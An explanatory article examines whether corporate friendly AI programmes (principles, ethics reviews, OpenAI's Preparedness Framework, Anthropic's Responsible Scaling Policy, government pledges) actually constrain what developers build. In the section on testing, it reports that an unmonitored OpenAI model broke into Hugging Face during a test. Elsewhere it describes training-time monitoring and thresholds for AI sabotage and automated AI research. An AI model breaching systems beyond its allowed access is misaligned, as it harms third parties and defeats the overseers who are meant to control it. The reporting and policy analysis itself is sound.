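# Friendly AI programmes at technology companies and whether they constrain what developers build

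## What is a friendly AI programme at a technology company?

A friendly AI programme is everything a technology company sets up to keep its AI safe for people. It can include published principles, a team that reviews models before launch, a document on dangerous abilities, a pledge to a government, or an unusual kind of board. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Google and Anthropic (the maker of the Claude models) each run one, and some smaller developers have at least parts of one. Most of this is voluntary. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence written with guidance from over 100 experts, found that only a few jurisdictions had begun to turn such practices into law. The same companies compete hard to sell the systems their programmes are supposed to restrain, and people disagree about whether the programmes change what the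 companies build.

### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase "friendly AI" is older than OpenAI and Anthropic. It comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used it for the technical goal of ensuring that AI systems able to make plans in the real world act in ways that benefit people and do not harm them. The definition concerns behaviour rather than internal design, so a friendly AI need not have anything like a human instinct for friendship. Yudkowsky also wanted a solution that would keep working after large gains in the AI's intelligence, which ruled out any method that works only while the AI is weak or believes something false. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction, defines it more plainly as an AI whose actions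 are, on the whole, good for humanity. Researchers have since mostly dropped the term, and LessWrong's wiki entry *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* dates the switch to "AI alignment" to around 2015.

A company's friendly AI programme is a set of arrangements among people: who tests the model, who can block it, and what the company has told the public. Friendliness in Yudkowsky's sense, by contrast, is a property of a machine. A firm could build a harmless system with no procedures at all, or follow all its procedures and still build a harmful one because the technical methods are imperfect. A programme can determine how much effort goes into the technical problem, and whether the company holds a model back while the problem remains unsolved.

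Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that a nonprofit can add safety features long before anyone needs them, but that researchers at a company may have little say over how much time and money goes to safety. The company also may not want a very scrupulous product (his example is a data-mining system that argues with the chief executive against layoffs). He therefore proposed a lower standard for companies, including those that seriously expected to reach superhuman AI. He said they should build each structural safety feature one step before the system needs it and, for the rest, include the 10% of the content that provides 90% of the function. He assumed that the business would set the safety budget.

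### Frontier models, training and release

The highest-stakes commitments concern frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models when a company builds them. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as writing, programming and analysing images.

In training, a developer feeds a model enormous amounts of text and other data and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine what the model produces. This requires many specialised chips and can take months. In post-training, the developer then refines the model for particular tasks and tries to shape its behaviour, for instance by teaching it to refuse certain requests. Bengio and colleagues report that a growing share of the improvement in models comes from post-training.

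Release means letting people outside the company use a model. Usually the weights stay on the company's computers and customers reach the model through an app or a paid connection, so the company can still add a filter or shut off access. Some developers instead publish the weights. Anyone can then download, run and modify the model, which is called open-weight, and the developer cannot take it back.

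A commitment could change a decision at any of these points. Managers might put off a training run, spend longer on refusals, limit the first release to vetted customers, or drop the model. Staff can use a powerful model inside the company for months before any customer sees it, and a commitment that covers only release does not restrict that use.

### The forms a programme takes

**Principles** are the most general form of friendly AI programme. In *Our principles*, published in April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set out five: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability (Altman, 2026). He promises to err on the side of caution under uncertainty and to relax constraints as evidence comes in. He also expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other developers on serious safety problems before going further. Under the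 principle of adaptability, OpenAI can change the other principles, but it promises to be open about when, how and why. None of these commitments includes a number or deadline, so an outsider would struggle to show that OpenAI had broken a principle.

**Review teams and boards** look at particular products. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, approves model releases, and other reviewers handle the many applications Google builds on those models. Google also has an AGI Futures Council of senior managers and directors of its parent company, Alphabet. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work.) The Council gives advice, so it has much less power than the forum, which must approve a model before its release.

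A **safety framework** is a document in which a company names the dangerous abilities it will test its models for and the protections it will add if a model turns out to have them. Google's Frontier Safety Framework sets "Critical Capability Levels", the points at which a model's abilities could pose severe risks without added protection. A recent addition covers models that could systematically manipulate the people who talk to them. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025.

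**Ownership and board structures** are meant to change who makes the final decisions. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a public mission alongside profit. Its stockholders elect the board together with a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. The Trust's appointees became a majority of the directors in April 2026, when the pharmaceutical executive Vas Narasimhan joined the board. This may not give the Trust real control. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, answers "Kinda" to the question of whether the Trust actually elects a majority.

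**Public pledges** are promises that several companies make together, usually at a government's invitation. Two of them matter most.

### What companies promised in 2023 and 2024

The first major pledge came out of Washington in July 2023. White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) has eight items. Signatories undertook to:

- attack their own models in search of dangerous flaws ("red-teaming"), with outside experts taking part
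- share information about risks with governments and one another
- protect unreleased weights from theft and from insiders
- reward outsiders who report weaknesses
- help users recognise AI-generated sound and images
- publish reports on what each major new model can and cannot do, including safety test results
- support research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
- build AI that helps with great challenges such as climate change and cancer.

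Some of these eight commitments mostly cover things a company would do anyway. The one on theft requires companies to treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property, which they would have good reason to protect without a pledge. An AI company can do much of what the last one requires by selling its products to hospitals. More important, none of the eight is a promise to withhold a model. A company that tested a model, found it dangerous, published the finding and released it anyway could argue that it had complied with the commitments as written.

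*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists the 16 companies that signed the commitments, in three rounds. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023, Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. The July 2023 wording covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market, so a company some distance behind the leaders could have built its next model without the pledge applying. From September, models were compared with each company's own best model instead. Nobody set up a mechanism to check whether the companies kept their promises.

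The second pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, went further. The British and South Korean governments announced it at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) names 16 companies. Nine had also signed in Washington: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other seven were xAI in the United States, Mistral AI in France, Naver and Samsung Electronics in South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai in China. More organisations joined later, and the UK government last added names to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* page (2024) in February 2025.

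Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), copied in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, commits companies to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable and to explain how they will stay below them. The strongest promise in either pledge is that, "in the extreme", a company will not develop or deploy a model "at all" if no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold.

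The promise to halt dangerous models commits a company to giving up a product, possibly a very valuable one. But each company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments and others "as appropriate", and judges for itself whether the remaining risk is low enough to proceed. A company may also let its approach "evolve in the future" if it explains why in public. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, welcomed the promise on the day it was announced and added that regulation would obviously have to accompany it.

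### When does a commitment constrain a company?

Signing a pledge, or even keeping it, is weak evidence that anything changed. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can make a company appear to be taking significant action when it has changed nothing. A commitment constrains a company only if it changes what the company builds, delays, restricts or drops, compared with what the company would have done without it.

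Larkfield, an invented company, has a new model due to go on sale on 1 March. It has published a rule that it will not release the model until its misuse filter stops 95% of test requests for help with biological weapons. In February the filter stops 80%. Engineers need until 12 April to reach 95%, a rival will launch in mid-March, and each week of delay costs Larkfield $10 million in sales. There are four possible outcomes.

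| Outcome | What happens at Larkfield | Release date | Release date with no rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule binds | Managers want to sell in March and wait only because of the rule | 12 April | 1 March |
| The rule coincides with commercial interest | Big customers refuse to buy without the stronger filter, so managers would have waited anyway | 12 April | 12 April |
| The company breaks the rule | Managers release with the 80% filter while the rule still stands | 1 March | 1 March |
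| The company rewrites the rule before it binds | Managers lower the bar to 75% in February, then release | 1 March | 1 March |

The two dates differ only when the rule binds. Yet an auditor who compared Larkfield's conduct with the rule in force on the day of release would find a breach in just one of the four cases. A company could therefore score high on compliance whether it gave up $60 million for safety or gave up nothing.

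A rule can also constrain a company partially. If Larkfield had sold the model in March to a few hundred vetted laboratories and made everyone else wait, the rule would still have constrained it to some degree. A rule that fails the test isn't necessarily worthless, and the people who wrote it aren't necessarily dishonest. Larkfield's engineers may have lowered the 95% bar because they learned it rested on a bad test, which would have been reasonable. A rule that only matches what customers want this year may constrain the company next year, if customers no longer want it.

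Nobody can observe the last column of the table for a real company, because the company makes each decision once, with its commitments already in place. Comparing firms that signed a pledge with firms that did not is only a partial substitute, since companies choose whether to sign and the more careful ones may sign first. Wang and colleagues found that earlier signatories of the White House pledge tended to score higher on their measure of compliance, but that could reflect what those companies were like before they signed.

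It is hard to tell from a company's decisions how much its safety framework constrains it. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards, after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The frameworks may have prompted these safeguards, but a company afraid of lawsuits and bad publicity might have added them without a framework. Fortune (2025) reported that a four-person safety panel at OpenAI has the authority to halt releases. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman that the panel had delayed some, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain's *Sept 2026 update* (2026). A delay ordered by the panel is better evidence of constraint than a published policy, because it suggests that somebody wanted to release the model sooner. To measure the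 constraint, one would have to know when managers would have released the model without the panel.

Outsiders can overestimate or underestimate how much a safety programme constrains a company. A company has good reason to credit its programme for a delay that really came from a shortage of chips or a buggy product. A rule may also work without leaving any trace, because engineers don't propose the kinds of model they know will never pass review. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies that sign a pledge later report what they did about each promise, in enough detail to show whether the promise changed what they did. Until companies do that, the best evidence comes from internal documents, sworn testimony and cases in which a firm visibly gave something up.

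## Do principles and review teams change what developers build?

Most decisions about an AI product never reach a chief executive or a safety board. An engineer picks the training data, and a product manager (the person who sets a team's priorities and schedule) decides whether there is time for one more test before launch. Principles and review teams have an effect only if they change some of those choices. Researchers have studied this mostly by interviewing staff and rarely by experiment, so there is plenty of evidence about the obstacles reviewers face but very little about how much difference they make.

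### Does reading a code of ethics change an engineer's choices?

The most direct experiment, *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018), concerns software in general. It tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computing, on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. The researchers asked each participant to imagine starting as lead developer at a fictional company. About half, chosen at random, read that the ACM code was the backbone of the company's culture and saw a short version of it. The rest read only that the company had strong ethical standards. Everyone then answered 11 short dilemmas, seven of them adapted from posts on a programmers' forum, about issues such as collecting user data and being honest with a customer. For each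 dilemma, they chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference to how students or professionals answered any of the 11 dilemmas. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars ran software that cut pollution only when it detected an official test. In that dilemma, 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code were willing to write test-evading software, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not.

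News of the real Volkswagen scandal may have had more influence. None of the 19 students who mentioned it said they would write the software, and those who did not mention it were significantly more willing. This is only a correlation, and students who follow the news may differ in other ways, but McNamara and colleagues suggest that teaching developers about infamous cases could work better than a code of ethics.

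The experiment recorded only what people said they would do, without pressure from a boss or a deadline, and a sample this size could miss a small effect. The control group had also been told that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a one-line statement, and nobody enforced the code. Several similar studies in other professions did find that people made fewer unethical choices when they had a code in front of them. The 2018 result is a good reason to doubt that giving engineers a document is enough, but it doesn't show that an enforced company rule would fail.

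Few researchers have run a better test since. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who do "responsible AI" work, the usual corporate term for work on fairness, privacy, transparency and safety. Only two of the studies included a controlled experiment.

Developers now also write principles into the instructions for AI agents that produce code. *Ethics by Configuration* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) examined 40,079 of these files from open-source projects and found statements matching an ethical principle in 39.4% of them. Many are concrete, such as a rule that the agent must get a person's approval before it acts. The researchers classified statements by content, not motive, so some are probably just good engineering practice. Whether the agents obey these statements is still untested.

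### How ethics staff gain and lose influence

Companies also hire people to press for these principles. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former ethics staff at technology companies. They had contacted more than 150, but many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice, so this small sample may not be typical.

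Interviewees mostly found product teams friendly, but they lacked authority over them. They could recommend a change but usually couldn't require one, so they had to persuade. One worked out who had influence on a team before presenting any results. Another, whom the researchers call Kate, rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" and instead offered to help the team make a better product. Staff had the most success when a team consulted them at the idea stage. Often, though, teams came to them after training the model and shortly before launch, when changes are hardest to make. "Sam", a former employee of a large company, said nobody was hostile, but teams would answer that they had no time and had to launch.

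Company targets made this harder. "James", an intern at a firm that depended on user engagement, had to find proof that the company would lose more money by leaving harmful activity alone than by slowing it down, but he never saw such concrete proof. When ethics staff gave engineers tools for measuring fairness, the engineers asked what score they had to reach, and often there was no agreed answer. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the working relationships that ethics staff relied on; James had three bosses in three months.

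People who raised problems could damage their own careers by slowing a launch, because promotions depended on launches and on targets such as revenue. "Dave", who had started his company's AI ethics work, quit because he expected to be the one telling teams to cancel a launch, with no protection if they turned on him. Many interviewees thought the risk was greater for people from marginalised backgrounds, and pointed to Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google in 2020 was widely reported.

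Ethics staff told Ali and colleagues that product managers held the real power. But the product managers in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2025) described themselves as "guardrails" who uphold standards set from above, rather than "gatekeepers" who decide what ships. The study drew on interviews with 25 product managers and a survey of 303 people in product roles. Some managers assumed that another team had already checked for harm, so engineers may leave the decision to a product manager who is leaving it to somebody else. Ali and colleagues wrote to ten product managers at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one of them had heard of a responsible AI team at their company.

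Smith and colleagues' survey also provides some of the better evidence that principles and policies help. Only 14.2% of respondents had run red-teaming or similar tests on an AI system, but the odds of having done so were about 14 times as high where the employer had a policy on generative AI. If 10% of staff ran such tests at firms with no policy, that odds ratio would imply about 61% at firms with one, or six times as many. The association could arise because careful firms both write policies and run tests. The answers are also self-reported, and some respondents only used AI tools rather than building them. Still, leadership commitment, principles and policies were each associated with greater use of all eight practices in the survey, which is hard to reconcile with the view that they never matter.

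In more than 120 of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, companies gave responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. In *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), a survey of software practitioners, 14 of the 22 people who prioritised meeting deadlines said that this interfered with ethical considerations. The group is tiny, but its answers fit what the interviewees described.

Practice has improved since about 2023, according to Deng and colleagues, five of whom work at Microsoft. In earlier studies, many developers had never tested a system for unfair results, and those who did test often improvised. More recent studies describe specialist jobs, routine tests and internal audits, and some companies count documentation towards an employee's performance targets. These findings show a change in how people work, but they are weaker evidence of a change in products, because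 a company can run many more tests and still launch the same products on the same dates.

### How a review can happen and change nothing

Suppose an ethics reviewer at Larkfield, the invented company with a model due out on 1 March, first sees the model on 15 February. The reviewer finds that it gives poor medical advice to older patients and recommends retraining it, which would take six weeks. The review is advisory, so the product manager can launch anyway. There is no time for a larger study, which might show how many patients the fault would affect, and the manager won't delay a launch on a suspicion. The reviewer could appeal to a vice-president, but Larkfield has no set procedure for that, and the vice-president's bonus depends on launching in March. The model goes out on time without the retraining, and Larkfield's records correctly show that a review took place and that the reviewer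 found the problem.

Reviewing the model in December would have made retraining cheaper, and requiring the reviewer's signature before anything shipped would have forced the manager to deal with the objection. Either change might have altered the result, but adding a second reviewer on 15 February probably would not have.

Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, uses "ethics suppression" for oversight that formally exists but has little practical effect on decisions. It can happen when reviewers can't escalate a concern, when schedules shrink, or when responsibility is spread over so many departments that nobody holds it. Frimpong distinguishes this from "ethics washing", in which a company adopts ethical language or structures mainly to look responsible. Managers who suppress ethics may sincerely want a review and still override it under pressure, whereas those engaged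 in ethics washing never meant it to restrict them.

More time and a right of veto could rescue a sincere programme that has lost its authority, but managers who only wanted a programme for show would have no reason to grant either. Outsiders find the two kinds of programme hard to tell apart, since both result in published principles and unchanged products. Frimpong's case studies of Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft rely on public documents and reports, which can show that oversight was weak but can't establish that competition weakened it.

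### A council, a safety team and a weapons pledge

Google announced an outside ethics council on 26 March 2019 and ended it nine days later. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) named eight members, who were to meet four times that year and consider hard questions such as facial recognition. Time reported that within a week one member had declined the invitation and Google staff were petitioning against another, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. Google said the council could not work as intended "in the current environment" and promised to find other ways of getting outside opinions.

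Google's council fell apart over who was on it, not because of launch pressure. Even if it had survived, its eight outside members would have met four times a year to offer "diverse perspectives", with no power to stop a product. We can learn little from its end about Google's internal reviewers, who stayed in place.

OpenAI's promise of computing power is a more serious case, because it involved something the company needed for its products. In July 2023 OpenAI set up the Superalignment team to work out how to control AI much more capable than people. It committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". ("Compute" means computing power, mainly time on specialised chips.) OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later. Six people familiar with the team's work said that it never got close to 20%, and that senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra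 chips (Kahn 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). Tech Brew, summarising a *New Yorker* investigation, puts the team's share at 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

The wording gave OpenAI a lot of latitude. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether to expect 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth. Under the second schedule, 1% to 2% in the first year would have been on track, but the team did not last into a fourth year. The refused requests are better evidence than any percentage, because they show that researchers had work ready to run and managers chose to use the chips for something else.

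Kahn's sources disagree about how the shortages developed, which affects whether the promise looks like ethics washing. Most said the shortages got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman and then took him back. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and the team's co-leader, had voted for the firing and never returned to work. By that account, the team lost the one person with enough standing to argue for its budget, which looks like a loss of authority. Another source said the shortages had been there from the start, which would make the promise look emptier.

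Sutskever and the other co-leader, Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. By August, Fortune (2024) had named eight more people who had left, including the co-founder John Schulman.

OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions about the computing power. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote publicly that they wanted "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. They planned to put more weight on testing models in development and less on theories about future ones. Holmes reported in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI also said it was moving the researchers into its main research organisation rather than keeping them "cloistered". This could help, because a safety researcher who works alongside the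 people training a model can catch problems early, whereas Ali and colleagues found ethics staff so isolated that product managers hadn't heard of them. But researchers spread across a larger department have no budget of their own to defend, and the old team had failed to get even the chips it was publicly promised.

Google's weapons pledge lasted much longer. In 2018 thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and published AI principles that ruled out weapons, along with surveillance that violates international norms. That October it dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. Google said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, and that parts of the contract required government certifications it did not have. Because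 it also lacked the certifications, it is impossible to say how much business the principles cost Google, but if they played any part in a decision that size, they were not just for show.

In February 2025 Google removed the list of applications it would not pursue. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, explained in a blog post that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead it. They wanted companies and governments with shared values to build AI that, among other things, supports national security. The new principles still promise human oversight and respect for international law and human rights. Removing the ban does not prove that Google went on to build a weapon. It does mean that Google could now build one without breaking a specific promise, and outsiders had no vote on the change. (Anthropic kept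 its own limits on military use and ended up in a dispute with the Pentagon.)

### Products that reviewers did stop

Internal review has sometimes stopped a product. In September 2021 the AI ethics chiefs of Google, Microsoft and IBM described several cases to Reuters. After weeks of discussion about racial and gender bias, Google's cloud business turned down a financial firm that wanted AI to help decide who should get loans. Google also blocked new features for reading people's emotions, Microsoft restricted software that imitates voices, and IBM refused a client's request for an advanced facial recognition system. Panels of executives or other leaders made these decisions, so they didn't depend on a product manager's agreement.

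These accounts came from the people who ran the programmes and date from before the rush to release chatbots. None of the products was central to its company's business. The accounts show that a panel with authority can turn away a paying customer, but not that it would hold back a flagship model while a rival was launching one.

A few of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed worked under a similar system, which required an impact assessment at the start of a project and then a committee's approval for any "sensitive use". Most of those few liked it, and several interviewees wanted ethics reviews to become as routine as security checks.

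Defenders of review teams can fairly say that much of the teams' best work is invisible, partly because engineers avoid proposing what reviewers would refuse. Kate's method also hides successes. If she gets a bias fixed by calling it a quality problem, the company records a better product and no ethics intervention. But a review team with no influence could make the same argument. A company could test it by logging what each product team first proposed, what the reviewers said, and what shipped. Outside researchers could also watch product teams at work, but only three of the 161 studies in Deng and colleagues' review did anything like that.

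## How does a safety framework decide whether a model is trained or released?

Under a safety framework, a company sets conditions for training and releasing a model before anyone knows how the model will turn out. Managers write down that if the model can do a certain dangerous thing, it must have certain protections before release, or even before training continues. Policy researchers call this an if-then commitment. It is meant to settle disagreements early, whereas an ethics reviewer who objects to a launch often has to persuade people late, when they are working to a deadline. How much the commitment constrains the company depends on who decides whether the model has the dangerous capability, and on how precisely the managers described the required protections.

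### From a named danger to a decision

A company usually names a danger, sets a capability threshold, tests the model, compares the results with the threshold, applies safeguards, decides whether to go ahead, and publishes an account. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) follows this procedure, and OpenAI applied it to a model called Astra in the summer of 2026.

OpenAI tracks three dangers: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. It counts only severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of senior staff, approves the account of how each harm could happen. The choice of dangers matters because a model can't cross a threshold for a danger that has none. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list in 2025, while Google has since added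 manipulation. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz finds it odd that Anthropic leaves cyberattacks off its core list.

OpenAI sets two thresholds for each danger. A model is High if it makes an existing route to severe harm much easier, and Critical if it opens a new one. In biology, High means giving a novice meaningful help to make a known threat, compared with what the novice could have done with the tools of 2021. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and write working attacks on them with no human help. These definitions are imprecise. An online critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, points out that the biology definition doesn't specify how many novices a model must help, so the threshold could be 0.01% of them or all of them.

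Company staff normally run the tests, and the results depend on how hard they try. A model often does better with extra software tools or more attempts, so a low score may only mean that the test was poor. OpenAI accepts that one round of testing shows the least a model can do. The critique objects that a threshold calls for an estimate of the most it can do, with a margin for error. During a test in July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what it could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assesses these dangers, that same month, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI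 preparedness team*).

Someone then has to compare the results with the threshold, and the answer may be unclear. In August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused some work and ran more tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that the model was Critical, the first the company had placed at that level.

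OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model it rates High, and security controls while it develops one. A model rated Critical also needs safeguards during development. In April 2025 OpenAI had not yet decided what those safeguards should be, so it promised to "halt further development" of any Critical model until it had specified a standard. OpenAI itself therefore sets the standard that would let it resume. The standard for High models is also loose. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a phrase that, as the critique observes, would fit any level of danger.

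On 18 August OpenAI announced more concrete safeguards, which require monitoring of every token (roughly, a word fragment) during the later, trial-and-error training of its most capable models. Constantin reports that the monitoring is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes and takes about 20% more computing power. OpenAI said the same day that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from December 2023, because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building.

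The Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs, but OpenAI's leadership can reject the recommendation. A board committee led by Zico Kolter oversees these decisions. The critique's author expected leadership to get its way even if all of these bodies objected. Kolter's testimony that the committee has delayed releases is evidence against that prediction, though it doesn't show how often the committee prevails.

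OpenAI promises to publish what it tested and why it went ahead, with redactions where it thinks them necessary. It brings in outside reviewers if it judges that a release warrants them. OpenAI declared Astra Critical on 1 September and released it widely with stronger protections on 3 September, the day it published its *Safety overview* (2026). Outsiders can use these publications to check that OpenAI went through the steps. It is much harder for them to check whether the safeguards were good enough, because the 2025 framework gives no figure for how much risk is acceptable.

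Google DeepMind uses much the same sequence. Its "early warning" tests are meant to flag a model before it reaches a Critical Capability Level, and its Launch Review forum approves releases. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 started from outcomes instead of abilities. Meta promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" any of the catastrophes it listed, and not to release one that would make such a catastrophe substantially easier. Because of the word "uniquely", the promise to stop development does not cover a model that offers only the same help as a rival's.

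### What Anthropic's policy requires now

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) used to resemble OpenAI's framework, with fixed protections for each level of danger. Anthropic rewrote it in February 2026 and dropped its promise to pause whenever safeguards were not ready. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December.

The policy has four thresholds. Anthropic asks whether its models could:

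- help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons
- replace the rare experts needed to invent new ones
- carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely, for instance from inside an AI company
- automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, above all in AI itself.

For each threshold, Anthropic lists separately what it will do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are much stricter. For automated research, Anthropic recommends security that even a team backed by a leading state could not defeat, and controls that even a company's chief executive could not get around. Anthropic has promised to carry out only its own list when a model crosses a threshold, and says of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

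Anthropic now reports on risk mainly at regular intervals rather than for each model. Every three to six months it must publish a Risk Report that estimates the danger from its models and explains whether the benefits justify it. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis of that model. It must do the same within 30 days of determining that a model in use inside the company poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. This internal-use rule covers some models before release, but it does not require Anthropic to stop using them.

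The company also keeps a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments". According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set a goal in February 2026 of finding ways past its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them, with a target date of 1 January 2027. Anthropic built an automated system, compared its findings with those of outsiders who had attacked its biological weapons filters between April and September, and declared the goal complete on 6 October. The goal was specific and Anthropic met it early, but Anthropic also chose the goal and judged the result. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, considers Roadmaps and Risk Reports valuable for transparency but notes that both still rely largely on self-reporting.

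### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what the company will train or release as a result. They then send their decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board and the Trust must approve a Risk Report in advance only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models create much of the risk anyway.

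The same two people propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The Trust cannot veto the changes, but it approves the choice of outside reviewers and can demand an outside review of a Risk Report. Mowshowitz noted that the Trust had not asked for an outside review of the August 2026 report.

The Trust's main power is to elect some of the board's directors and, generally, to remove them. But the founders will hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of its application to sell shares to the public. Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Even if they never do, replacing directors is a slow way to stop a release that the chief executive has planned for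 the following week.

Employees have some leverage too. At least 200 of them must receive each Risk Report without redactions, so they are in a position to know if the published version is misleading. Any employee can anonymously report a suspected breach of the policy.

### A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

A single condition in a safety framework can involve a lot of judgement, as Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows. The threshold addresses the danger that AI helps to build better AI, which then helps even more, until new abilities arrive faster than anyone can test them.

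Anthropic counts the threshold as met in either of two cases. The first is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Anthropic must "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate at which overall AI capabilities advance, compared both with the rate it would expect if AI contributed little to research and with the fastest rate it has seen under those conditions over at least three generations of models. Automation, and not just more staff or chips, must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further.

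Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. Two such years give a gain of 9 × 9 = 81, so a company moving at double the rate would gain 81-fold in one year rather than 18-fold. It would probably have to more than double its researchers' productivity, because twice the effort doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

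Anthropic has struggled to define the threshold precisely. In February 2026, under an earlier definition, it wrote that it was getting harder to confidently rule out that the threshold had been met, and that doing so took assessments "more subjective than we would like". It clarified the wording in April and changed it again in July to exclude cases where AI only keeps progress from slowing. Suppose the yearly gain would have fallen from 9-fold to 3-fold without AI tools, but the tools keep it at 9-fold. Progress is then twice as fast as it would be without them, since two years of 3-fold gains multiply to 9-fold. Anthropic would not count the threshold as met, because progress is no faster than before.

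The tests have also become less useful. Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability had "saturated" by August, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Models now score so well on them that the tests no longer separate a strong model from a stronger one, so Anthropic relies more on trends and forecasts.

In that August report, Anthropic estimated that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. However, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models had already crossed the threshold by mid-July. On 2 November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it told them that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.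 *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compared the successive filings and found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages.

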